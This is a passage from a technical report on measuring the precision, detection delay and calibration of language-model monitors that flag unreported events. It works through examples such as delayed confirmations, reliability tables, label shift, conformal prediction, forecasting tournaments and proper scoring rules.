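In the example, *q* is 0.77 after two weeks, and 77 ÷ (1,100 × 0.77) gives 9.1%. If the flags have different ages, the evaluator replaces the denominator with the sum of each flag's *q*. A flag from yesterday adds about 0.16, and one from two weeks ago adds 0.77.

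The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of *q*, which has two parts. An evaluator can estimate the delay among reported events from past flags, provided they are old enough for slow reports to have arrived. With only last week's flags, every delay in the data will be shorter than a week and *q* will be too high. The share of true events that never reach the news is much harder to estimate, because the news contains no record of them. An evaluator who assumed that every true event eventually gets reported would divide by 0.96 instead of 0.77 and get 7.3%.

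The formula also assumes that *q* is the same for new flags as for old ones. If the monitor starts catching events a week earlier, fewer of its flags will have a match after two weeks, and it may appear to have become less precise. False matches make the estimate too high. If websites repeated the rumours behind 20 of the false flags, the evaluator would count 97 flags as confirmed and estimate a precision of 11.5%.

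#### Investigating a random sample

A safer method is to investigate a random sample of the unresolved flags. The evaluator picks, say, 200 of the 1,023 and checks each one by calling people near the supposed event or looking at local records. About 2% of the unresolved flags are true, so the sample might contain four true ones. Scaling up gives 1,023 × 4/200, or about 20.5 true flags among the 1,023. Adding the 77 confirmed flags makes about 97.5 out of 1,100, a precision of 8.9%.

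This estimate needs no model of delays, and it includes events that would never have reached the news. But with four true flags in a sample of 200, the 95% confidence interval for overall precision is fairly wide, from about 7.5% to 11.7%. Checking the sample at 20 minutes per flag would take 67 hours.

The sample has to be random. An editor who investigates the most promising flags will find more true ones, and scaling up from those would exaggerate the monitor's precision. Some flags will also remain unresolved after an honest attempt to check them. If ten of the 200 do, the evaluator can calculate precision with all ten counted as false and again with all ten counted as true, which gives a range of 8.9% to 13.5%. That wide range is more informative than a single figure based on a guess about the ten.

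### Plotting delay against false alarms

Precision and sensitivity don't measure how early a flag comes. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) gives an example from a different problem, detecting when a language model's response is failing. For one of the models tested, four of the alarms separated failed responses from sound ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but they differed in how early they warned. Three gave early warning of 35%, 58% and 99% of failures. The fourth went off only when the response reached its maximum length. It gave no early warnings and lagged the failure by 3,440 tokens (words or parts of words).

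An activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve plots false alarms on the horizontal axis and detection delay on the vertical axis. The evaluator picks a threshold, such as flagging everything the model rates at 50% or higher, and runs the monitor over the test period. The false alarms per week and the average time from the start of a real event to the first correct flag give one point on the curve. Repeating this at other thresholds gives the rest. Lowering the threshold usually shortens the delay but adds false alarms. A better monitor has a curve closer to the bottom left corner.

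Suppose two monitors watch for factory fires that reach the news after six hours:

| False alarms per week | Average delay, monitor A | Average delay, monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 hours | 5.0 hours |
| 10 | 2.5 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 50 | 2.2 hours | 0.8 hours |

Which monitor is better depends on how many false alarms a newsroom can check. If an editor has time for only one a week, A is better, and it flags fires three hours before the news on average. B is the better choice for a newsroom that can check 50, because its average lead is more than five hours.

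Missed events have no delay to average, but leaving them out would favour a monitor that caught only the easiest fires. One solution is to count each missed fire as detected when the news broke, after six hours.

Unresolved flags affect these axes less than they affect precision. In the example with 1,100 flags, counting every unresolved flag as a false alarm gives 1,023 false alarms instead of 1,000, an error of about 2%, whereas measured precision was too low by almost a quarter. Finding out when each event began is harder. The fire service may know when a fire started to within a few minutes, but for an outbreak the uncertainty can be as long as the lead the evaluator wants to measure.

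### Hits by chance

A lenient matching rule can count a fabrication as an early signal if a similar event happens later. On 4 April 2024, X's trending news section promoted a headline that its chatbot Grok had written, "Iran Strikes Tel Aviv with Heavy Missiles". No such strike had taken place. According to the AI Incident Database's *Grok AI on X Created and Promoted False Iran Missile Strike News*, users had been spamming the platform with the fake story. Nine days later, Iran attacked Israel with drones and missiles.

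A rule that accepted any Iranian attack on Israel within two weeks would have scored the headline as correct, with a lead of nine days. The rule from the live test rejects it, because the attack began after the flag. The distinction also matters in practice, because someone who believed the headline on 4 April would have looked for casualties in Tel Aviv that day and learned nothing about when an attack was coming.

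Grok's other famous hit was openly a guess about the future. In an exercise published on 25 February 2026, The Jerusalem Post pressed four chatbots to name the day of a possible US strike on Iran. Grok chose Saturday 28 February, and the United States and Israel attacked that day. The OECD's AI incident monitor entry, *AI Models Pressured to Predict US Strike Date on Iran*, also describes the exercise and refers to the strike only as a possibility. Within minutes of the attack, people online said Grok had predicted it.

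The hit is less impressive the more often guessing would succeed. Suppose that in late February there was a 60% chance of a strike within the next ten days, with each day equally likely. A guess naming a single day would then be right 6% of the time (60% ÷ 10). If four chatbots named four different days, one of them would be right 24% of the time, and people would have shared that chatbot's answer whichever chatbot it was. Sentinel's forecasters had put the chance of a strike by 8 March at 38%, which would make the figures about 4% and 15%.

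The chatbots named more than four days. ChatGPT said 1 March and then 3 March, Gemini gave a window from 4 to 6 March, and Claude settled on 7 or 8 March after initially refusing to name a date. With Grok's answer, they covered eight of the nine days from 28 February to 8 March. Under the 60% assumption, there was a 48% chance that one of those eight days would be correct.

Grok's reasoning, which tied its choice to the outcome of talks in Geneva, may have been sensible. But it had no access to the secret plans, and an Israeli defence official told Reuters that planners had set the date weeks earlier. One correct answer doesn't show whether the reasoning was good or the model was lucky. Ten dated answers from the same model, all recorded before the events, would be a much better test.

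The same calculation applies to a monitor's flags. In the earlier example of 100 ports, each with a 1% chance of a serious accident per day, a flag for a random port and day would match an accident 1% of the time. The match rate would rise to 6.8% if the evaluator accepted an accident on any of seven days, and to 25% with a 28-day window. These figures assume that accidents are independent and equally likely at every port. When they aren't, the evaluator can repeatedly shuffle the dates of the monitor's own flags and count the matches each time. The real flags are evidence of some skill only if they match clearly more often than the shuffled ones.

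### What recent tests have measured

Few of the recent tests of early warning with language models resemble the live test above. In *EpiGuard* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a language model collects official disease data, chooses a forecasting method and writes a warning. Wei and colleagues scored the system on how accurately it predicted the next four weeks of official figures for five respiratory infections in China and ten diseases in the United States. Its errors were about 10% and 14% smaller than those of the next-best system. In one case study, of the intestinal infection cyclosporiasis, the forecast rose before the authorities issued an outbreak notice. Wei and colleagues do not report how often the system predicted a rise that never came, so this single success is weak evidence of early warning.

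In *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent*, Zeng, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to decide when a language model has seen enough posts to judge whether a claim is a rumour. On a dataset of conversations about newsworthy events, their best system used 20.5% of the posts and reached a macro-F1 score of 0.646, which averages its performance on rumours and non-rumours. The same language model scored 0.604 when it judged from the first post alone. "Early" here means early in the conversation, which may have started after the news broke, so the score doesn't show whether the system would recognise a true claim that no outlet had reported.

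The Dutch study of doctors' notes comes closer. Run retrospectively on notes from February 2020, its system found a small cluster of unusual consultations from before the Netherlands' first confirmed COVID-19 case. If those patients had COVID-19, the notes contained a real early signal. But the researchers already knew the pandemic had arrived, and one cluster can't show how many similar clusters would have been false alarms.

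*Integrated Deep Learning Surveillance of Unknown Pathogens with Pandemic Potential* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.90 between its model's estimates of pneumonia cases and the real numbers in a simulation. The researchers note that this doesn't establish that the estimates rise before the cases do, and they call for further tests, such as following the system forward in time.

*Early Warning of Infectious Disease Outbreaks Using Social Media and Digital Data*, a 2025 review, found that many studies reported leads of one to three weeks over official reports. In one exceptional case, news coverage came an average of 43 days before official alerts. A system could therefore achieve such leads by using published news. Some studies that used only social media had the longest leads, but their precision varied widely.

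None of these tests recorded a language model's flags before any report existed and then counted how many were true. Such a test would not take an especially large effort. A monitor that raises eleven flags a day would produce 1,100 in 100 days. After two more weeks of waiting and the 67 hours of work on a random sample, the evaluator could estimate the monitor's precision and how many of its true flags came before every published report.

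## How can the model's probabilities be calibrated for unreported events?

A log of past flags can be used to correct the probabilities that a model attaches to new ones. Suppose the monitor in the earlier example gave each of its 1,100 flags a probability, and investigators later established which 100 were true. A reliability table groups the flags by stated probability and compares that figure with the share that were true:

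| Stated probability | Flags | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 455 | 5 | 1.1% |
| 30% | 292 | 12 | 4.1% |
| 50% | 165 | 15 | 9.1% |
| 70% | 74 | 14 | 19% |
| 90% | 114 | 54 | 47% |

The model ranks the flags well, but its probabilities are far too high. A calibration map converts them to match past outcomes. The simplest map is the table, which tells the editor to treat a new flag that the model rates at 90% as 47% likely.

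### Scoring and fitting a map

The Brier score, which Sentinel reports for its forecasts, and the logarithmic score both measure how good the probabilities are. In both, *p* is the stated probability, and lower is better:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a true flag and 0 for a false one

logarithmic score = average of −ln *p* for true flags and −ln(1 − *p*) for false ones

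A false flag at 90% adds 0.81 to the Brier total and 2.30 to the logarithmic total. At 47%, it would add only 0.22 and 0.64. Over all 1,100 flags, the averages are:

| Probabilities used | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.146 | 0.46 |
| 9.1% for every flag | 0.083 | 0.30 |
| Corrected by the map | 0.064 | 0.22 |

The model's own probabilities score worse than giving every flag the same 9.1%, and the corrected ones score better than both. (The last row is slightly too good, because the same flags both fit and test the map. A fair test would use later flags.)

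The logarithmic score is more sensitive than the Brier score to errors about rare events. If one flag in 100 is true and a model gives every flag a probability of 0.1% instead of 1%, its logarithmic score gets about 25% worse, but its Brier score gets less than 1% worse.

With real data, the shares in a reliability table jump around by chance, so evaluators usually fit a smoother map. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

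log-odds of corrected probability = *a* × log-odds of stated probability + *b*

Changing *b* multiplies all the odds by the same factor. Changing *a* moves the probabilities towards or away from 50%. In the table, *a* is 1 and *b* divides all the odds by ten, so odds of 9 to 1 become 9 to 10, or 47%.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a flag with a higher stated probability is never less likely to be true. It puts the past flags in order of stated probability and merges neighbouring groups that break this rule. If 12 of 60 flags in one group were true (20%) and 6 of 40 in the next group up (15%), it merges them into one group with 18 of 100, or 18%. It can follow a curve of almost any shape, but it needs more data than Platt scaling, so Platt scaling is usually safer for a new monitor with few known outcomes.

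### Why a balanced test set misleads

The invented model's odds are ten times too high because half the flags in its calibration set were true, while in use there are ten false flags for every true one. In the calibration set, 54 of 100 true flags and 6 of 100 false ones got a score of 90%. The score was accurate there, since 54 of those 60 flags were true, and its likelihood ratio was 9. In use, 100 true flags come with 1,000 false ones. At the same rates, 54 true flags and 60 false ones get a score of 90%, so only 54 of those 114 flags are true.

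The correction is easiest in odds:

corrected odds = stated odds × (prior odds in use ÷ prior odds in the test)

For a flag at 90%, this gives odds of 9 × (1/10 ÷ 1), or 9 to 10. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent formula for medical models. Developers deliberately train many of these models on data that is more balanced than the data they will be used on.

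In the chemical-plant example, an evacuation alert was worth issuing if the probability of a real event was above 25%. An editor who used the uncorrected probabilities would issue 645 alerts, 95 of them for real events. With $2 million lost per false alert and $6 million saved per true one, those alerts would lose $530 million overall. With the corrected probabilities, the editor would issue only the 114 alerts in the top group and gain $204 million. Flores and colleagues point out that a calibration map needs to be accurate mainly around the threshold where someone acts. For this alert, it matters little whether the lowest group is at 1% or 3%, because both are far below 25%.

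The formula assumes label shift, which means that only the proportions of true and false flags change between the test and actual use. True flags in use have to resemble true flags in the test, and the same applies to false flags.

Knowing the new base rate is not enough without some such assumption, because many different maps can produce the same average probability, as *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) shows. The model's stated probabilities average 34%, so multiplying each by 0.27 would also bring the average down to 9.1%. But that map would give the strongest flags 24% instead of 47%, and the editor would issue no alerts.

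#### The firestorm study

*Contextualized Early Detection of Online Firestorms* (Shala, Mandl and colleagues, 2026) tests an early-warning system for online firestorms, which are sudden waves of collective outrage at a person, company or group, on balanced data. The system gives GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the first five comments of a Reddit thread, then the first ten, and so on up to 100. Each time, the model estimates the share of negative comments, the level of escalation and the number of people fuelling the conflict. The system issues a warning when all three estimates reach set thresholds and the model judges that a firestorm is emerging or under way.

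The researchers chose the thresholds using 40 firestorms and 40 calm threads, then tested them on 60 of each. The system caught 59 firestorms, after an average of 8.6 comments, and raised 13 false alarms, for a precision of 82%.

A warning therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 4.5 (98.3% divided by 21.7%). If one in 11 monitored threads became a firestorm, about 31% of warnings would be correct. If one in 100 did, about 4% would be.

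The thresholds also depend on the ratio of calm threads to firestorms in the data. Shala and colleagues chose them by maximising a score that weighted sensitivity twice as heavily as false-alarm rate, with a small penalty for late warnings. This allows up to two extra false alarms for each additional firestorm caught when calm threads and firestorms are equally common, but up to 198 when there are 99 calm threads for each firestorm.

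Adjusting for the base rate would not fully correct these figures, because the label-shift assumption probably fails. Of the 100 calm threads in the full dataset, 85 came from science forums, which supplied none of the firestorms. Political forums supplied 40 firestorms and only three calm threads. The test therefore contained very few ordinary political arguments, which are probably the hardest threads to tell from a firestorm. A company monitoring political forums could easily see a false-alarm rate well above 21.7%. One person labelled all the threads, so every result depends on that person's idea of a firestorm.

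### Outcomes that arrive first

Calibrating a news monitor has a further difficulty, because the evaluator learns some outcomes long before others. The first flags to be resolved are mostly about events that the news picked up quickly, and a map fitted to them describes that kind of event. Suppose a model has given 60% to 100 flags from a capital city and 100 from remote districts:

| | Capital | Remote districts |
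|---|---|---|
| True flags | 80 | 40 |
| Confirmed within two weeks | 72 | 8 |
| Refuted within two weeks | 8 | 2 |
| Still unresolved | 20 | 90 |

Across both places, 120 of the 200 flags are true, so the model's 60% is right. But 80 of the 90 resolved flags are true, so a calibration map fitted only to those would raise 60% to 89% and make a calibrated model overconfident. The error would be largest in the remote districts, where the right figure is 40% and early warning may be most useful.

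*Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) studies how to train models when some labels arrive late or never. Dropping the unresolved cases or counting them as negative biases the result. In the example, counting them as negative would lower the figure from 60% to 40% overall, and to 8% in the remote districts.

#### Weighting by the chance of being resolved

The remedy is to give more weight to confirmed flags from places where confirmation is rare. If 90% of true flags from the capital reach the news within two weeks, but only 20% of those from remote districts do, each confirmed flag represents 1/0.9 true flags in the capital and five in the remote districts. The capital's 72 confirmed flags then represent 80 true ones, and the remote districts' eight represent 40. Since each place had 100 flags, the correct shares of true flags are 80% and 40%. This is the same correction for delay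 used to measure precision in the live test, applied separately to each place and each stated probability.

Medical researchers have a similar problem when doctors verify mostly positive test results. According to *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, this biases estimates of a test's accuracy, and many corrections assume that the decision to verify depends on the test result. News coverage breaks that assumption because it depends on whether the event happened. The weights must therefore be based on the probability that a true flag is confirmed, which is hard to estimate when few events are ever reported.

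Large weights also make the result unstable. By chance, news reports could easily have confirmed five or eleven remote flags instead of eight, and the estimate would then have been 25% or 55%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) reports the same weakness in medical data. In one simulated dataset, the corrected AUROC ranged from 0.550 (nearly useless) to 0.852 (good) as the number of missed cases varied between zero and four.

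In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) use the model's own calibrated probabilities in place of missing outcomes, so an unresolved flag at 60% counts as 0.6 of a true flag until its outcome arrives. This correction recovered sensitivity in some of their tests on real data but only partly corrected precision. The method is also somewhat circular for a news monitor, because its bias depends on how well calibrated the probabilities already are. The probabilities should also fall the longer a flagged event goes unreported. In the capital, 80% of the original flags were true, but only 40% of those still unresolved after two weeks were (eight of 20).

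#### Separate maps and investigated flags

Calibration should account for the evidence behind a flag as well as its location. A model may assign 60% to a flag it inferred from indirect clues, a flag based on a single post, and a flag based on separate reports from three residents. If 20%, 50% and 85% of such flags, respectively, have proved true in the past, a single calibration map will be wrong for at least two of the three, because it adjusts every 60% to the same number. The evaluator can instead fit separate maps for flags with no independent source, one source, and several sources, counting copies of the same post as one source.

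Splitting the data this way soon leaves few flags in each group. If 10 of 20 flags in a group were true, the real share could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. With Platt scaling, a reasonable compromise is to use the same *a* for all groups and fit a different *b* for each.

The most useful addition is a random sample of unresolved flags, like the one in the live test. In the earlier example, the evaluator knew the outcomes of 127 of the 1,100 flags after two weeks, which leaves 973. If investigators check 200 of those, each should count about five times in the fit, since it represents about five unresolved flags. Gaikwad estimates that the usable amount of data is roughly:

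*n* × *q* + *B*

Here *n* is the number of cases, *q* is the share whose outcomes arrive in time, and *B* is the number investigated at random. In the example, checking the 200 flags would raise the total from 127 to about 327. Gaikwad's proof assumes that the learner is given the probability that each unresolved case is positive, and leaves open how to estimate that probability from incomplete data. A monitor can best estimate it from the randomly investigated cases.

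### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a probability. For a flag, the set can be "true", "false" or both. The evaluator chooses an error rate, such as 10%, and uses past flags with known outcomes to decide which answers to include. The method guarantees that the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time on average, even if the model's probabilities are poor.

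When most flags are false, this guarantee can be worthless. If one flag in 11 is true, answering "false" every time is right 91% of the time, which satisfies the guarantee without detecting anything. Applying the guarantee separately to true and false flags prevents this. In the reliability table, the rule could then be:

| Stated probability | Set | What the editor does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | "false" | Gives the flag low priority |
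| 30–70% | "true" or "false" | Looks for more evidence |
| 90% | "true" | Checks the flag at once |

The sets would contain the right answer for 95% of the true flags and 94% of the false ones. But 60 of the 114 flags with the set "true" would be false. The guarantee limits the share of false flags that get the wrong set, and there are so many false flags that even a small share outnumbers the true ones.

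All versions of the basic guarantee assume that past and new flags are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A change in the stream of events breaks this assumption, so a monitor calibrated on factory fires in spring has no guarantee during a war, or after a new platform starts supplying half its posts. Calibrating only on quickly resolved flags also breaks it, since they differ from the flags that still need a decision. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) allows the proportions to change between the training data and the calibration data, but new cases must still come from the same distribution as the calibration data.

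### What forecasting shows

Forecasting tournaments provide the best evidence on whether models can give good probabilities before anyone knows the answer. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (*p* = 0.935). The score compares the logarithms of the two teams' probabilities, and a gap of 0.26 points is roughly the difference between giving 50% and 50.1% to what happened. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points, roughly the difference between giving it 41% and 50%.

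Professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking. Adding more bots did not help, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points. The scores depend on both calibration and knowledge, so they don't show how well calibrated the bots were. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports a similar result on another benchmark, which compares models to people with exceptional forecasting records.

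#### Training on later outcomes

Developers can also train models directly on what happened later. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire by a given date. The model saw only articles from before a cutoff. It answered each question eight times, and training made an answer more likely if it scored better than the average of the eight.

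The researchers compared five ways of scoring the answers. On 965 new questions, the two most familiar scores gave these results:

| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Trained on the Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Trained on the logarithmic score | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. (In the reliability table at the start, it is about 0.25.) Training with the logarithmic score cut calibration error by more than half but only slightly improved the model's ability to separate events that happened from those that didn't, as measured by AUROC. The main comparison used one training run for each score, so the small differences between the two trained models may be due to chance.

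An earlier paper from the same group, *Future-as-Label* (2026), found that asking a model repeatedly and taking the median answer helped less than training on outcomes. Xu et al. (2026) note in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that rewarding a model only for correct answers does not penalise overconfidence, since a right answer earns the same reward at 60% confidence as at 99%.

#### Why detection is a different task

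A monitor estimates whether an event has already happened, whereas a forecaster estimates whether it will. Someone may know that a plant has a 5% chance of a serious fire this year and still not know whether this morning's post about smoke there is genuine.

Turtel and colleagues instructed their model to "treat established facts in the context as true" and reason forward from them. For a monitor, the main question is whether those facts are true. A model could become an excellent forecaster under these instructions without learning to recognise an invented post.

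Forecasting questions also come with a named event, a deadline and, nearly always, an answer. Turtel and colleagues left out questions without a clear answer and used later news articles to determine the outcomes. A monitor has to choose which events to flag, and some of the real events it flags will never be reported. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) is closer to detection in one respect, because its model must produce both the answer and a probability. It uses a version of the Brier score that rewards both accuracy and a well-calibrated probability.

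### Rewarding "possible, unconfirmed"

The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper, meaning that a model gets its best average score by reporting the probability it actually assigns to an event. A model that assigns 30% therefore can't improve its average score by reporting 90%, or by staying silent, as long as silence is scored as a forecast of the event's base rate.

The same principle works for reports in words. Suppose an evaluator uses these points:

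| Report | If true | If false | Best choice when the probability is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Below 10% |
| "Possible, unconfirmed" | +0.9 | −0.1 | 10–80% |
| "This has happened" | +1.1 | −0.9 | Above 80% |

A model that is 30% sure scores best by being honest about its uncertainty. On average, it earns 0.2 points for "possible, unconfirmed", loses 0.3 for "this has happened" and gets nothing for silence. Flores and colleagues explain that any proper score amounts to a combination of thresholds like these, so an evaluator can set them to match real decisions, such as when to call a plant and when to warn the public.

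These points still favor bold flags when the evidence is strong. A model that is 90% sure earns an average of 0.9 points for "this has happened" and 0.8 for "possible, unconfirmed". This advantage is small, though, and imperfect training could produce a model that always hedges. Scoring "this has happened" at +1.9 if true and −4.1 if false would make the difference between the two reports' scores five times larger. The threshold would stay at 80%, but the advantage at 90% confidence would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 points.

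Bold flags score worse if the evaluator counts unresolved ones as false. With the delays in the earlier example, the news confirms only 16% of true flags within a day and 77% within two weeks. A flag that is 90% likely to be true would appear to have a 14% chance after one day and 69% after two weeks, and "possible, unconfirmed" would score better both times. Waiting longer would not help, because 20% of true events never reach the news. Even a flag that was certain to be true would appear to have at most an 80% chance, which is not above the threshold, so "this has happened" would never score better than "possible, unconfirmed".

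Leaving unresolved flags out has the opposite effect. Suppose the news confirms 77% of true flags and someone refutes 5% of false ones. Among flags with a 30% chance of being true, 87% of the resolved ones will be true, so the model would learn to announce such flags as fact. Accurate scoring therefore depends on the same weights and random investigations as an accurate calibration map.

No experiment has measured whether proper scores make a monitor less likely to issue bold flags that turn out to be true. Turtel and colleagues found that their trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original did. This was mostly an improvement, since only 28.5% of the test questions resolved "yes" and calibration improved, but they did not report separate results for surprising events that did happen. A developer could check this by keeping a set of early flags that investigators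 later confirmed, along with similar false flags, and comparing the model's probabilities before and after training. If the probabilities for the true flags fall as much as those for the false ones, the model has become more cautious without getting any better at telling them apart.
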